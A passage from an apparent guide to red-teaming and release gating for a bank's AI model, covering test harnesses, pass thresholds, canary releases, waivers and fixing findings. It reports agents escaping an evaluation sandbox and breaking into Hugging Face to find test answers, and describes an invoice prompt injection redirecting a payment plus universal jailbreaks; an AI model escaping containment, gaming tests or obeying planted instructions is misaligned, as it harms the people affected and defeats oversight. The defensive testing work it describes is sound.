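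Repeated text, such as a system prompt, is much cheaper because Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for input that its servers have recently processed and kept. If 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens are the same in every test, 1,000 tests on Fable 5.2 cost about $28 instead of $44. Anthropic also halves its prices for batch processing, which returns results later. This suits scoring saved replies, but not running an adaptive attack. Banks that must keep data in one region may pay more, since Anthropic charges 10% extra for processing only in the US and OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing of its newer models.

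### One run, step by step

Whatever its size, an automated run on the test copy follows the same steps.

1. Start a copy of the assistant with the prompt, filters and settings under review, invented customers and a dummy ledger. Send one message that the filters should block and one that they should pass, to confirm that they are on.
2. Load the tests and check that the files are valid.
3. Send the tests, up to 20 at once, with a time limit for each test and another for the whole run.
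4. Score the replies and tool calls, and count errors separately.
5. Save the replies, scores, logs and version numbers in a restricted store.
6. Return pass, fail or inconclusive, then delete the copy.

Current tools cover most of these steps, but some of their defaults and examples don't suit a bank. For the first step, Microsoft's *Configure AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry* describes running tests in non-production or controlled environments to avoid affecting users. In the practice application that NVISO attacked, the email and document tools returned made-up data instead of contacting real services. Such tools are safe to test with but can't show whether the payment system would have refused a transfer, so the bank's dummy ledger should enforce the real limits.

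In the second step, a person needs to read the tests, and a program needs to check their format. Red Hat's documentation includes sample harm categories for a fictional bank, two of which cover customers who want to report suspected fraud or renegotiate a debt. That bank may have reasons to keep its assistant away from both subjects. But if another bank used the list unchanged, it would record a successful attack every time its assistant helped a fraud victim.

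Errors are the likeliest way for a broken run to pass. Red Hat's process marks any reply with an HTTP error code as a refusal, without consulting the judge. There is some logic to this, since some filters signal a block with an error code, but a crashed server would look like a perfect defence. Promptfoo's sample script divides the passes by the passes plus the failures and leaves out errors. Suppose 1,000 tests produce 297 passes, 3 failures and 700 errors because the bank has hit its provider's rate limit. The pass rate is

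297 / (297 + 3) = 99%,

comfortably above the script's 95% mark, even though most of the tests never got an answer. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, a run that reaches its total time limit marks every remaining test as an error, so a run that stopped halfway could pass in the same way. The bank therefore needs a limit on errors as well as a pass mark.

The last step depends on an exit code, a number that a program returns to the pipeline when it finishes, where zero means success. Promptfoo returns 100 when tests fail and 1 for any other error. Strands Agents' *Command-line interface*, part of a toolkit for building agents, uses 1 for failed tests, 2 for bad input and 3 for an unexpected error. A bank that switched from Promptfoo to Strands and kept its old script could mistake a successful attack for a technical fault and rerun the tests. garak has no option to set a pass mark for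 the whole run, so a bank using it would have to write a small program that reads the report and returns a pass or fail result.

Stored test results should be traceable and protected from leaks. Promptfoo can label each result with the pipeline's run number and the exact code version. Several of its sample configurations also create a link for sharing the results online, which the bank should remove because the results may contain working attacks. Another setting strips the replies from the saved results, but then nobody can check the scoring. DefectDojo, a program for tracking vulnerabilities, can import the hit log from NVIDIA's garak and turn it into findings for engineers to work on. It merges hits that share a probe, target and scorer, so an attack that worked 40 times produces one finding.

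### What to pin and what to log

Pinning a component means fixing its exact version, so that it changes only when someone decides to change it. If the assistant and the attack tool both change overnight, nobody can tell which one caused a worse result. Promptfoo's samples fetch the latest version of the tool on every run, so a new release could alter the attacks or the grading even if the bank changes nothing. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* gives a safer example that specifies the version of the agent under test and of each scorer.

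The bank should pin the versions of the attack library, the scorer and the testing tool, and of the model if its provider offers fixed versions. It still needs new attacks, so it should update these components deliberately, perhaps monthly, after running the old and new versions against the same release.

Some components can't be pinned to a version, such as a filter that an outside vendor updates at will. For these, the log should record the time of each call and any version number the service returns. Setting a random seed in garak lets it repeat its own random choices, but doesn't make a model hosted outside the bank repeat its replies.

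Testing tools can save time and money by storing a reply and reusing it when the same message comes up again. Promptfoo's pipeline example keeps replies for 24 hours, and in 2025 the tool's documentation gave the default as 14 days. A live test that read stored replies would miss a silent update, so scheduled runs should turn this feature off. A nightly scan may also need the setting that forces Promptfoo to write new attacks, because by default it does so only when it detects a change.

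### Rate limits and secrets

Automated tests need their own request allowance because providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute. If the tests share an account with the live assistant, a nightly scan could use up the allowance and make users' requests fail. If the live input filter draws on the same allowance and fails open, the scan would also let attackers' inputs through unchecked.

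Running 20 tests in parallel can also produce far more than 20 calls, since each test may involve the model, two filters and a scorer. UK AISI warns users of Inspect that custom tools and scorers may call other services with their own rate limits. Promptfoo automatically waits longer between retries when a provider refuses a request because of a rate limit. garak's documentation recommends contacting the target's operator before running a very high number of parallel requests, because the operator may mistake dropped requests for a fault.

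The pipeline also needs credentials for each service. Promptfoo recommends encrypting them, giving each one as little access as possible and replacing them regularly. Red Hat's configuration refers to a stored key by name, so the key never appears in the file. Microsoft prefers to avoid keys and have the program log in with an identity that the cloud platform recognises. Whichever method the bank uses, the test credentials should work only on the test copy and have a spending limit. Anyone who can edit the pipeline may be able to make it print its keys, but a stolen test key would then give access only to a dummy ledger.

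### Isolation and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the test without the production classifiers that block dangerous hacking because it wanted to see the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could reach an internal service for installing software. Agents got onto the internet through that service and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

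OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, after agents caused an outage, the company opened a security incident. It closed some of the gaps and resumed the evaluations, and on 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning during much of its other work, but not during these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

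OpenAI also believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. This is the developer's own judgement after the event, but its later tests support it. Models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. But testers sometimes have to switch safeguards off, as the bank does whenever it tests the bare model, and the barriers around the test are then the only protection.

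A bank's assistant is much less likely to break out than a model in a hacking test, but the same precautions apply. The test copy's network should block every connection except the few the copy needs, such as the one to the model's provider. The bank should have someone test each permitted connection by attacking it, since OpenAI's agents escaped through one. The copy should share no passwords, databases or software stores with the live bank. The attacking model needs the same restrictions as the assistant, especially if it can run code. The bank should also monitor the test environment during every run, even routine ones.

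Someone on duty must have the authority to stop a run. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such precautions can slow a company down, and Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that OpenAI temporarily reduced its pace of testing.

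### Observe-only mode and canary releases

A version that passes its tests may still behave unexpectedly on live traffic. In observe-only mode, a new filter scores customers' messages and logs what it would have blocked, while the old filter still decides what to block. Both filters process the same messages, so the bank can compare their results directly. If the results differ on 3,000 of a week's seven million messages, reviewers can read a sample of only those 3,000.

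Shadow testing, which runs a new filter or model on live traffic without affecting what customers see, works well for detecting over-blocking. It reveals little about determined attackers, who don't change their approach when the filter blocks nothing. It is also less useful for a new model than for a new filter, because the customer sees only the old model's replies and the rest of the conversation follows from those. Any payment the new model proposes has to go to a dummy ledger.

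In a canary release, the new version makes real decisions, but only for a few users at first. If the bank gets a million requests a day, giving the new version to 1% of customers exposes it to about 10,000 requests a day. If over-blocking rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the new version will block about 30 honest requests a day instead of 10, and staff who review the blocks should notice quickly. But if the bank gets 100 attacks a day, only about one will reach the new version. A week without incident therefore covers only about seven attacks, far too few to show that the new version stops them.

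The bank should choose the 1% by account, not by message. Otherwise an attacker could resend the same message until it reached the weaker version. The bank should also keep the old version running so that it can switch everyone back within minutes.

For an ordinary filter change, the bank might observe for a week, release it to 1% of accounts for two days, then to 10% for another two, then to everyone. If thieves are already using an attack that the new filter stops, waiting that long would do more harm than some extra over-blocking. In that case, the bank should run the short check, turn the filter on for everyone, and have people review its blocks from the first hour.

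## Setting the thresholds that block a release

A release gate uses test results to decide whether a release can ship, and the bank has to choose the thresholds. Suppose it requires 95% of tests to pass. A test passes when the assistant does what it should. If Release 42 scores 96% in the morning and 94% in the afternoon without any changes, the gate would allow it after the first run and block it after the second.

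### Why the same version can pass once and fail once

Models usually choose each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one type of response (refusal, partial help or full help) across the 20 runs. On the one model where Larsen checked this, a single run matched the majority verdict of all 20 for 92.5% of requests.

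Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests changed verdict. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digit of the result. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this because it controls only the deliberate randomness.

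The judge that scores the replies also adds variation. For 154 requests, one of Larsen's models gave five identical replies at temperature zero, yet the judge's verdicts were mixed on nine of those requests. Larger models may vary less, and Larsen used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so the bank should measure its own variation by running one release several times.

### How often a 60-test gate is wrong

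With 60 tests and a 95% pass mark, the gate allows three failures. If every test has the same chance p of passing, the chance that the version gets through is

P(release) = Σ C(60, k) (1 − p)ᵏ p⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 3,

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests fail. A version with a true pass rate of 97% gets through 89% of the time, so the gate wrongly blocks it about 11% of the time. A version at 92%, which the bank wants to stop, gets through about 28% of the time.

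If a team submits ten changes a day, the gate would block about one good change daily. Programmers would soon learn to rerun the test or ask for a looser threshold.

| Gate | Blocks a 97% version | Releases a 92% version |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tests, 95% mark | 11% | 28% |
| Same gate, up to three attempts | 0.1% | 63% |
| 60 tests, 90% mark | 0.2% | 80% |
| 370 tests, 95% mark | 2% | 1% |

Rerunning the tests and lowering the pass mark both eliminate false alarms, but they also let most of the bad versions through. Adding more tests is the only way to reduce both false alarms and missed bad versions.

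If the bank reuses the same 60 tests and most of them always pass or always fail, scores vary less from run to run than calculated, but they still depend on which 60 tests were written.

### More runs, fixed settings or a comparison

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a formula for the number of tests needed on each of two versions to detect a fall from pass rate p₁ to p₂:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

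The z values come from the normal curve. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting only falls, z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of catching a real fall, z₂ is 0.842. A fall from 97% to 93% therefore takes

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0291 + 0.0651) / 0.04² ≈ 364

tests per version, or roughly 370 with a few spare for errors. With only 60 tests on each, the bank would catch that fall about a quarter of the time. A fall from 97% to 95% takes nearly 1,200. The 400 attacks in the bank's short check are thus enough to notice a four-point fall but not a two-point one.

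Running each test several times is the simplest way to get more data, though ten runs of one attack give the bank less information than ten different attacks. Larsen compares single runs with a majority vote, which suits a study of typical behaviour. A release gate should instead count every run, because a majority vote would let through an attack that works four times in ten, and a thief can retry. Among the requests that ever got full help in Larsen's data, the median expected number of tries to get it was two.

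Fixing the settings makes results more repeatable but has drawbacks. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, made a server's arithmetic independent of batch size and got identical output from 1,000 runs of a small model. The slowdown was about 61.5%, which another team later cut to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why developers mostly use this technique for debugging and verification rather than live services. A bank that rents its model can't change the provider's arithmetic. It could set the temperature to zero for tests, but then the test copy might no longer match the live assistant. Fixed settings are most useful when an engineer wants to reproduce a failure.

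Detecting a regression takes fewer tests when the new version and the last release are compared on the same ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares guardrails this way, using McNemar's test, which counts only the tests on which two systems differ. Suppose release 41 passes 388 of 400 tests and release 42 passes 380. If the releases were equally good and the results were treated as separate samples, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But suppose the paired results show that ten tests passed on 41 and failed on 42, while two did the reverse. If the releases were equally good, a split at least that bad for release 42 would occur about 2% of the time.

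The bank can reuse release 41's stored results if the tests, scorer and settings haven't changed, which halves the number of tests it has to run. If it has tested release 41 so often that it knows the pass rate almost exactly, about 155 tests on the new version are enough to detect the four-point fall.

### Stopping early

If a version fails four of its first ten tests, running another 360 is hardly necessary. But checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look decisive produces extra false alarms. Five evenly spaced checks at a nominal 5% error rate give a false alarm about 14% of the time. A standard remedy from clinical trials, used by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, is to plan the number of checks in advance and apply a stricter limit at each.

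Bhardwaj adapts an older method, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which updates a running score after every test. To distinguish a 97% version from a 93% one, each failure adds ln(0.07/0.03) = 0.847 to the score, and each pass adds ln(0.93/0.97) = −0.042. With a 5% chance of blocking the good version and a 20% chance of releasing the bad one, the limits are

release at ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.558, block at ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.773.

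38 passes in a row release the version, and four failures within the first 18 attempts block it. At either of those pass rates, the test takes roughly 90 to 110 attempts on average, compared with about 155 for a fixed-length test. A version with a pass rate near 95% takes longer and may stay between the limits, so the bank needs to cap the number of attempts and treat the result as inconclusive if the test reaches the cap.

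The tests have to run in random order, or a batch of easy ones at the start could lead to the release of a bad version. The pass rate when testing stops is also a biased estimate, because a lucky or unlucky streak often triggers the stop. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), which adapts the method for large online experiments, includes a correction for this bias. Teams using its approach also state the largest decline they would accept at launch, a limit that is best set before anyone sees the results.

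The advertised reductions in testing need to be read with some care. Arviv and colleagues cut the amount of testing for 206 image-and-text models by 80%, but they started from a very large benchmark and accepted an uncertainty of 2.5 points either way. Bhardwaj reports 78% fewer trials, 22 instead of 100, but every agent in that experiment passed every trial, so the figure shows how quickly the method clears a version with no failures. Bhardwaj had yet to run the planned trials with deliberately weakened agents.

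### Four rules for a gate

Most teams will want several rules for blocking a release, because an overall pass rate treats a leaked account balance and a slightly rude reply as equal failures.

| Rule | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate above a fixed mark | A broad decline | One disastrous fault among hundreds of passes |
| No severe known failure | The return of a fault the bank has already found | New faults, and intermittent ones if each test runs once |
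| No worse than the last release | A sudden fall, even if the score is still above the mark | A slow decline, and faults that both releases share |
| Limit on over-blocking | A filter that stops attacks by refusing nearly everything | Missed attacks |

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) shows why a severe failure needs its own rule. It describes a system for testing AI applications that combines measures such as cost, speed and policy compliance into one weighted score. Even in the weighting meant for cautious users, compliance counts for a quarter of the score, so a version that broke the policy every time could still score 0.75 out of 1. Maiorano therefore fails any version that violates the policy limits, whatever its overall score.

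The rule against severe failures works only if each test is run enough times. A fault that appears in one run in ten has a 90% chance of escaping a single run, but only a 4% chance of escaping 30. More runs also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake, so a severe failure should count only once an exact check or a person has confirmed it. A confirmed failure, such as a payment to a thief, still counts however many later runs pass, unlike a failure in an unreliable software test, which programmers often ignore if the test passes when rerun.

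Teams can easily misread "no worse than the last release" as "no statistically significant fall", a rule they could satisfy by running too few tests to detect one. The bank should require enough tests to detect the decline it cares about. It should also compare each release with a fixed pass rate or an older reference release. Otherwise, ten releases in a row could each lose half a percentage point, taking the pass rate from 97% to 92% without any release looking much worse than the last.

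Measuring over-blocking needs the largest sample because the rates are so low. By Bhardwaj's formula, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes around 6,200 honest requests per version, and the short check has only 100. The bank can run the large set through the input filter alone, which takes little compute, and use the short check to catch a filter that has started blocking every request.

Adding rules also increases false alarms. Four independent rules that each wrongly block 5% of good versions together block about 19% of them. Bhardwaj therefore requires stronger evidence for each failure as the number of comparisons grows, which is sensible for pass rates but not for a confirmed theft.

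Bhardwaj also allows the gate a third result besides pass and fail. A version passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate lies above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and goes to a person. This rule is strict enough that, with a 95% threshold, 60 passes out of 60 would be inconclusive, and a version with no failures would need 73 tests to pass. An inconclusive result should first lead to more tests, up to a maximum set in advance.

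### A gate in use for four weeks

Little published evidence shows how such gates behave in practice. The most detailed account, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), follows a marketing assistant through 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases. The assistant was still in development and had no outside customers. Each change to the main code triggered a run. The test set grew from 59 to 133 questions, though a few runs used smaller sets.

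| Measure | Needed for release | Automatic rollback below |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 56% |
| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% | 63% |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrive | Under 15 seconds | – |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 66.5% |
| Answers that cite evidence when they should | At least 80% | 56% |

The gate promoted a version that met every target, rolled back one that fell below 70% of any percentage target, and held anything in between for the engineers to examine. It promoted 36 runs, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came at the start, when only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any. The median run took under seven minutes, and each added test took about six seconds, which most teams could accept.

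Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some measures removed. Without the evidence measure, the gate would have promoted both bad versions. Removing the safety measure changed no decisions.

The safety score also barely moved, and it changed only when somebody changed the questions. It was 97% in every run with 59, 86 or 133 questions, 98% in every run with 83 or 88, and 96% in every run with 50 or 106. The task score varied more, from 91.5% to 100%. Most likely, the same one or two safety tests failed every time and the rest always passed, perhaps because the tests mainly checked whether the system had sent a message to the right component.

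A safety gate that changed no decisions may still be useful, since nothing in the study suggests that any of these versions had become less safe. But the study also gives no evidence that the gate would have caught a version that had. Someone who reads "safety: 97%, passed" 20 times might feel reassured, even though the score gives them almost no information about the latest change.

The limits would also be too loose for a bank, since a third of the safety tests could fail before the automatic rollback. No promoted version led to a later rollback, but this is weak evidence that the promotions were sound, because the same gate made both judgements. Two people who reviewed 60 individual results agreed with each other on 83% of them, and with the gate on 67% and 63% respectively. Much of that gap arose because 16 of the 20 failures in the sample were for slowness, which a reader can't see in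 the text. However, a language-model judge rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features.

### Planted faults, large and small

A better way to test a gate is to give it a version that was broken on purpose. In the companion study, Maiorano removed key safety rules from the prompt of an assistant that sorts support tickets. Policy compliance fell from 0.967 to zero on 60 customer-support tickets and from 0.933 to zero on 60 IT tickets. The gate rejected both versions.

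Falls of 0.97 and 0.93 are so large that a handful of tests would have caught them, and so would an engineer who tried the assistant for a minute. Faults that appear only some of the time are harder for a gate to catch.

A dangerous release usually includes a real improvement to the product. In Maiorano's study, a revised prompt, which was not a planted fault, made the assistant faster and, on the IT tickets, slightly better at sorting. But its policy compliance fell by about eight points on both sets of tickets, from roughly 97% to 89% on one and from 96% to 88% on the other. Maiorano ran 600 tickets per prompt on each set, enough to show the fall clearly. A comparison with 60 tests on each version would have missed it almost half the time.

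Maiorano also planted a milder fault that biased the sorting. The gate rejected that version too, including on the IT tickets, where compliance had dropped by only 0.02, or one or two tickets. Two runs of an unchanged prompt could easily differ by that much. Maiorano doesn't report how often the gate rejects an unchanged version, so the gate may have caught every bad version partly because it rejects almost anything.

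The bank can measure both errors. It could send release 41 through the gate 20 times and count the blocks, then test copies with increasingly large faults, such as one sentence deleted from the prompt or a filter threshold raised from 0.58 to 0.65. Bhardwaj lists similar changes, including dropped instructions and a swapped model, for checking what a set of tests can detect.

### Waivers

Sometimes the bank will have good reason to release a version that failed. A waiver is written permission to do so. In Maiorano's case study, engineers would have examined any version on hold, which makes sense for finding the cause. But whoever would be held responsible for any harm should decide whether the bank accepts the risk, rather than the engineers, because they built the version and usually have a deadline.

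The roles and periods below are invented.

| Failed rule | Who may sign | Longest waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed P0 | Nobody | None |
| Confirmed P1 | Heads of security and of the affected business, together | 7 days |
| Overall pass rate, or comparison with the last release | Head of security | 14 days |
| Over-blocking | Head of customer service | 30 days |

A product manager can ask for a waiver but not grant one. The waiver should list the failed tests, the reason for releasing anyway, any temporary protection (such as a lower transfer limit) and the date the waiver expires. After that date, the pipeline should block further releases until someone fixes the fault or signs the waiver again.

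Blocking a release leaves the old version running, which is not always safer. If a new test finds a P0 fault in both release 41 and release 42, blocking release 42 does not protect users from it, and the bank should switch off the affected tool. If release 42 exceeds the over-blocking limit but stops an attack that people are already using, a short waiver of the limit is probably right.

The frequency of waivers also helps show how well the gate is working. If managers sign one every week, either the gate is wrong too often or the bank has stopped taking it seriously, and the records should show which. Pressure to loosen a limit is sometimes legitimate. In Maiorano's study, reply times rose as the question set grew and included harder questions, and one late run reached 14.6 seconds against a limit of 15. A few more hard questions might have blocked every release, regardless of quality. The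 bank should allow such a limit to change, but only between releases, with a written reason and an estimate of how many bad versions the new limit would let through. Someone who proposes the change on the afternoon a release fails is asking for a waiver and should use that procedure.

### Tuning to the test set, and hidden tests

A team can also pass without changing the threshold, by blocking only the attacks in the tests. This needn't be dishonest. Engineers see that an attack got through, add a phrase to the filter, and the test passes, though a reworded version of the attack may still work.

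Young's study suggests how large the gap can be. It tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, most from public collections and 145 written for the study. The best performer overall, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. An IBM model's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some guardrails had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts also used a different kind of attack, with many disguised as business or research requests, and may have been harder. Either way, a buyer who looked only at Qwen3Guard's public score would have badly overestimated the filter.

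Maiorano argues that the marketing assistant's tests avoided this problem, since the success rate fell as questions were added. But the average would also fall if the team had tuned the system to the old questions and then added harder ones. To tell these explanations apart, the bank should report results for the old and new tests separately, and also run the previous release on the new tests.

The best remedy is a set of tests that the engineers never see. Someone outside the product team writes them to cover the same policy with different wording and some different kinds of attack, and also includes honest requests. The engineers learn only whether the version passed and, if it failed, which broad kind of harm was involved. The filter's vendor shouldn't see the tests either, which rules out sending them through its testing service.

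Hidden tests become less useful with repeated use. Engineers need to see an attack to fix a dangerous fault, so each attack the bank discloses has to move to the ordinary regression suite and be replaced. Even pass-or-fail results reveal something if the team can retry every hour, because it can keep whichever version happens to pass. The bank could run the hidden set only before major releases and replace perhaps a quarter of it each time. If the hidden tests pass at a much lower rate than visible ones of similar difficulty, the visible score shouldn't count for much in the release decision.

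## Fixing what was found, retesting and watching production

A release gate can stop a faulty version, but someone still has to fix the fault. Suppose one of the bank's testers uploads a plumber's invoice containing a line of faint text, and the assistant prepares a £240 payment to an account the tester controls. The confirmation screen still shows the plumber's name, so a customer would probably approve the payment.

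### From report to cause

The tester's report should include the invoice, the whole conversation, the tool calls and the version of every component. An engineer then repeats the attack 20 times on a fresh test copy, and it works seven times. The same invoice without the hidden line never redirects the payment, which confirms that the line is the cause.

The success rate before the fix determines how many clean runs the bank needs afterwards. If an attack worked in 35% of runs, seven clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time without a fix. If it worked in only 5% of runs, the bank needs 59 clean runs for the same assurance. If the fix did nothing, an engineer who reran the rarer attack only 20 times would still see no successes 36% of the time.

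The invoice attack also works repeatedly through the ordinary app, so it is a P0 under the bank's scope. Because the live assistant has the same fault, the bank immediately switches off payments from uploaded documents, before finding the cause.

Findings that look minor are harder to rate because they can become serious in combination. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time, giving an attacker control of the computers the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Before the bank rates a finding as minor,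 someone should check it in combination with other open findings.

The engineer follows the invoice through the logs to find the layer at fault. The input filter scanned only typed text, so it never received the words in the image. The model treated those words as an instruction. The check on the tool call confirmed that the payee's bank was real and that the amount was within the limit. The model also wrote the text on the confirmation screen, so the screen showed the name on the invoice instead of the name on the receiving account. Fixing any of these might have stopped the attack, but the screen is the most urgent because it could hide a wrong payee in other attacks too.

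### Kinds of fix

The times below are rough estimates for a bank that rents its model.

| Fix | Time to deploy | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking rule | Hours | Until an attacker rewords the message | Blocks honest messages that use the same words |
| New threshold | Hours | Helps only against attacks that already get fairly high scores | More over-blocking on every topic the filter covers |
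| Retrained classifier | Days to weeks | Covers many rewordings, but not every new idea | May introduce errors elsewhere, so it needs a full retest |
| Retrained model | Weeks to months, usually by the provider | Can cover a whole family of attacks, until the next model | May change unrelated behaviour |
| Removed tool or permission | Minutes to switch off, days to redesign | As long as the restriction stays in place | Customers lose a feature or have to do more themselves |

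The bank will often need both a quick fix and a lasting one. The quick fix should have an expiry date, or it may become permanent through neglect.

The right fix also depends on the cause. Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI changed the product's code, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained classifiers, depending on the weakness. The institute had also found configurations in which harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier would not have fixed those, because the classifier never received the content. Similarly, a new threshold would not stop the bank's invoice attack.

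### Why a narrow patch passes its test

The engineer's first fix extracts the text from each image and blocks any invoice with a phrase like "new bank details", which appeared in the hidden line. This stops the original attack. Another tester then writes 40 variants that reword the instruction to redirect a payment, translate it, or move it to a PDF or an email. The tester runs each variant ten times and also submits 2,000 legitimate invoices. The results are invented.

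| Version | Original attack, successes in 20 runs | Variants that worked at least once, of 40 | Honest invoices blocked, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 7 | 26 | 2 |
| Blocking rule | 0 | 19 | 31 |
| Retrained classifier that also reads text in images | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| New payment rule | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The blocking rule passes the original test but lets nearly half the variants through. The underlying fault is that the assistant follows instructions in documents, and the rule matches only one wording of such an instruction. Rerunning the original attack can't show whether that fault is fixed, because the engineer wrote the rule to match that example. The rule also blocks 31 honest invoices, because real plumbers sometimes change banks.

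Under the new payment rule, the payment system writes the confirmation screen itself and refuses to pay any account that the customer hasn't added by hand. The zero in that row is more convincing than a zero from a filter, because the payment system enforces the rule however the attacker words the text. Customers have to do a little more work, which the count of blocked invoices doesn't measure. The rule also doesn't protect against a dishonest plumber who is already a saved payee and hides an instruction to pay more than the invoice shows, so the testers should try that attack next.

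The tester should show the engineers only half of the 40 variants and keep the rest hidden for the retest.

### Closing the finding and maintaining the regression suite

Someone other than the engineer who made the fix should run the original attack, the variants and the honest invoices on the exact configuration that will go live. If the version also passes the release gate, the bank releases it, repeats the original attack through the live app from its own test accounts, and closes the finding. Until then, the finding's status should be "fixed, awaiting verification".

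The original attack, a few variants and some matching legitimate requests then go into the regression suite. At 15 findings a month and five attacks per finding, the suite would grow by 900 attacks a year, but the bank's short check has room for only 400. One attack per finding could go into the short check and the rest into the nightly scan. Even so, new findings alone would fill the short check in just over two years, so someone has to merge attacks that test the same weakness.

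Old tests can also stop working without anyone noticing. If a redesigned upload screen rejects the test invoice because of its file format, the attack never reaches the assistant and the result looks like a pass. Once a quarter, the bank should run the suite on a copy of the system with the relevant fixes removed and repair any attack that no longer works there. Tests also need updating when policy changes. If the bank gets a licence to give investment advice, some answers that used to count as failures become correct.

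OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has retired two older sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum to show further progress. That makes sense for measuring progress, but a regression test that every version so far has passed may still catch the return of an old fault. The bank should run such tests less often instead of deleting them.

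### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak

The final retest is easy to miss. In its system card for GPT-5.5 (a developer's published account of a model's safety tests), OpenAI describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking in 2026. In six hours of expert work, the institute developed a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent.

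OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguard stack. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final configuration worked.

There is some evidence that the final safeguards were stronger. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak found by other outside testers. The updates may well have stopped the institute's jailbreak too, but that was a different attack, and OpenAI's account of the test doesn't include a result for it on the final configuration. Under the bank's rules, the finding would still be awaiting verification.

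A bank can reduce this risk by comparing the test copy's settings with those of the release before the testers start. It should also reserve time for a second attempt, since a retest on the last day before launch leaves no time to fix a configuration error and test again.

The 2025 collaboration had more room for mistakes because the institute and OpenAI met about weekly for months, and each round of attacks led to changes and then another round. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Universal attacks still existed, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

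Fixing one universal jailbreak does not rule out another. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak still got GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time, to help with cyberattacks.

### Retesting GPT-6 Astra

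For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes reruns of all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, a new round of attacks by its latest automated attackers, and a 24-hour programme for responding to new findings.

The reruns found no material regressions. None of the previously reported hacking jailbreaks, or systematic variations on them, succeeded on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This is a high bar for the attacker, because a jailbreak that got some forbidden advice but no working attack would not count. The searches for new methods found more jailbreaks that got help developing attacks. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place and is still testing them, but it gives no success rates for the retests.

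Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the safeguards and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which required unlocking forbidden help without making the model much worse at the task.

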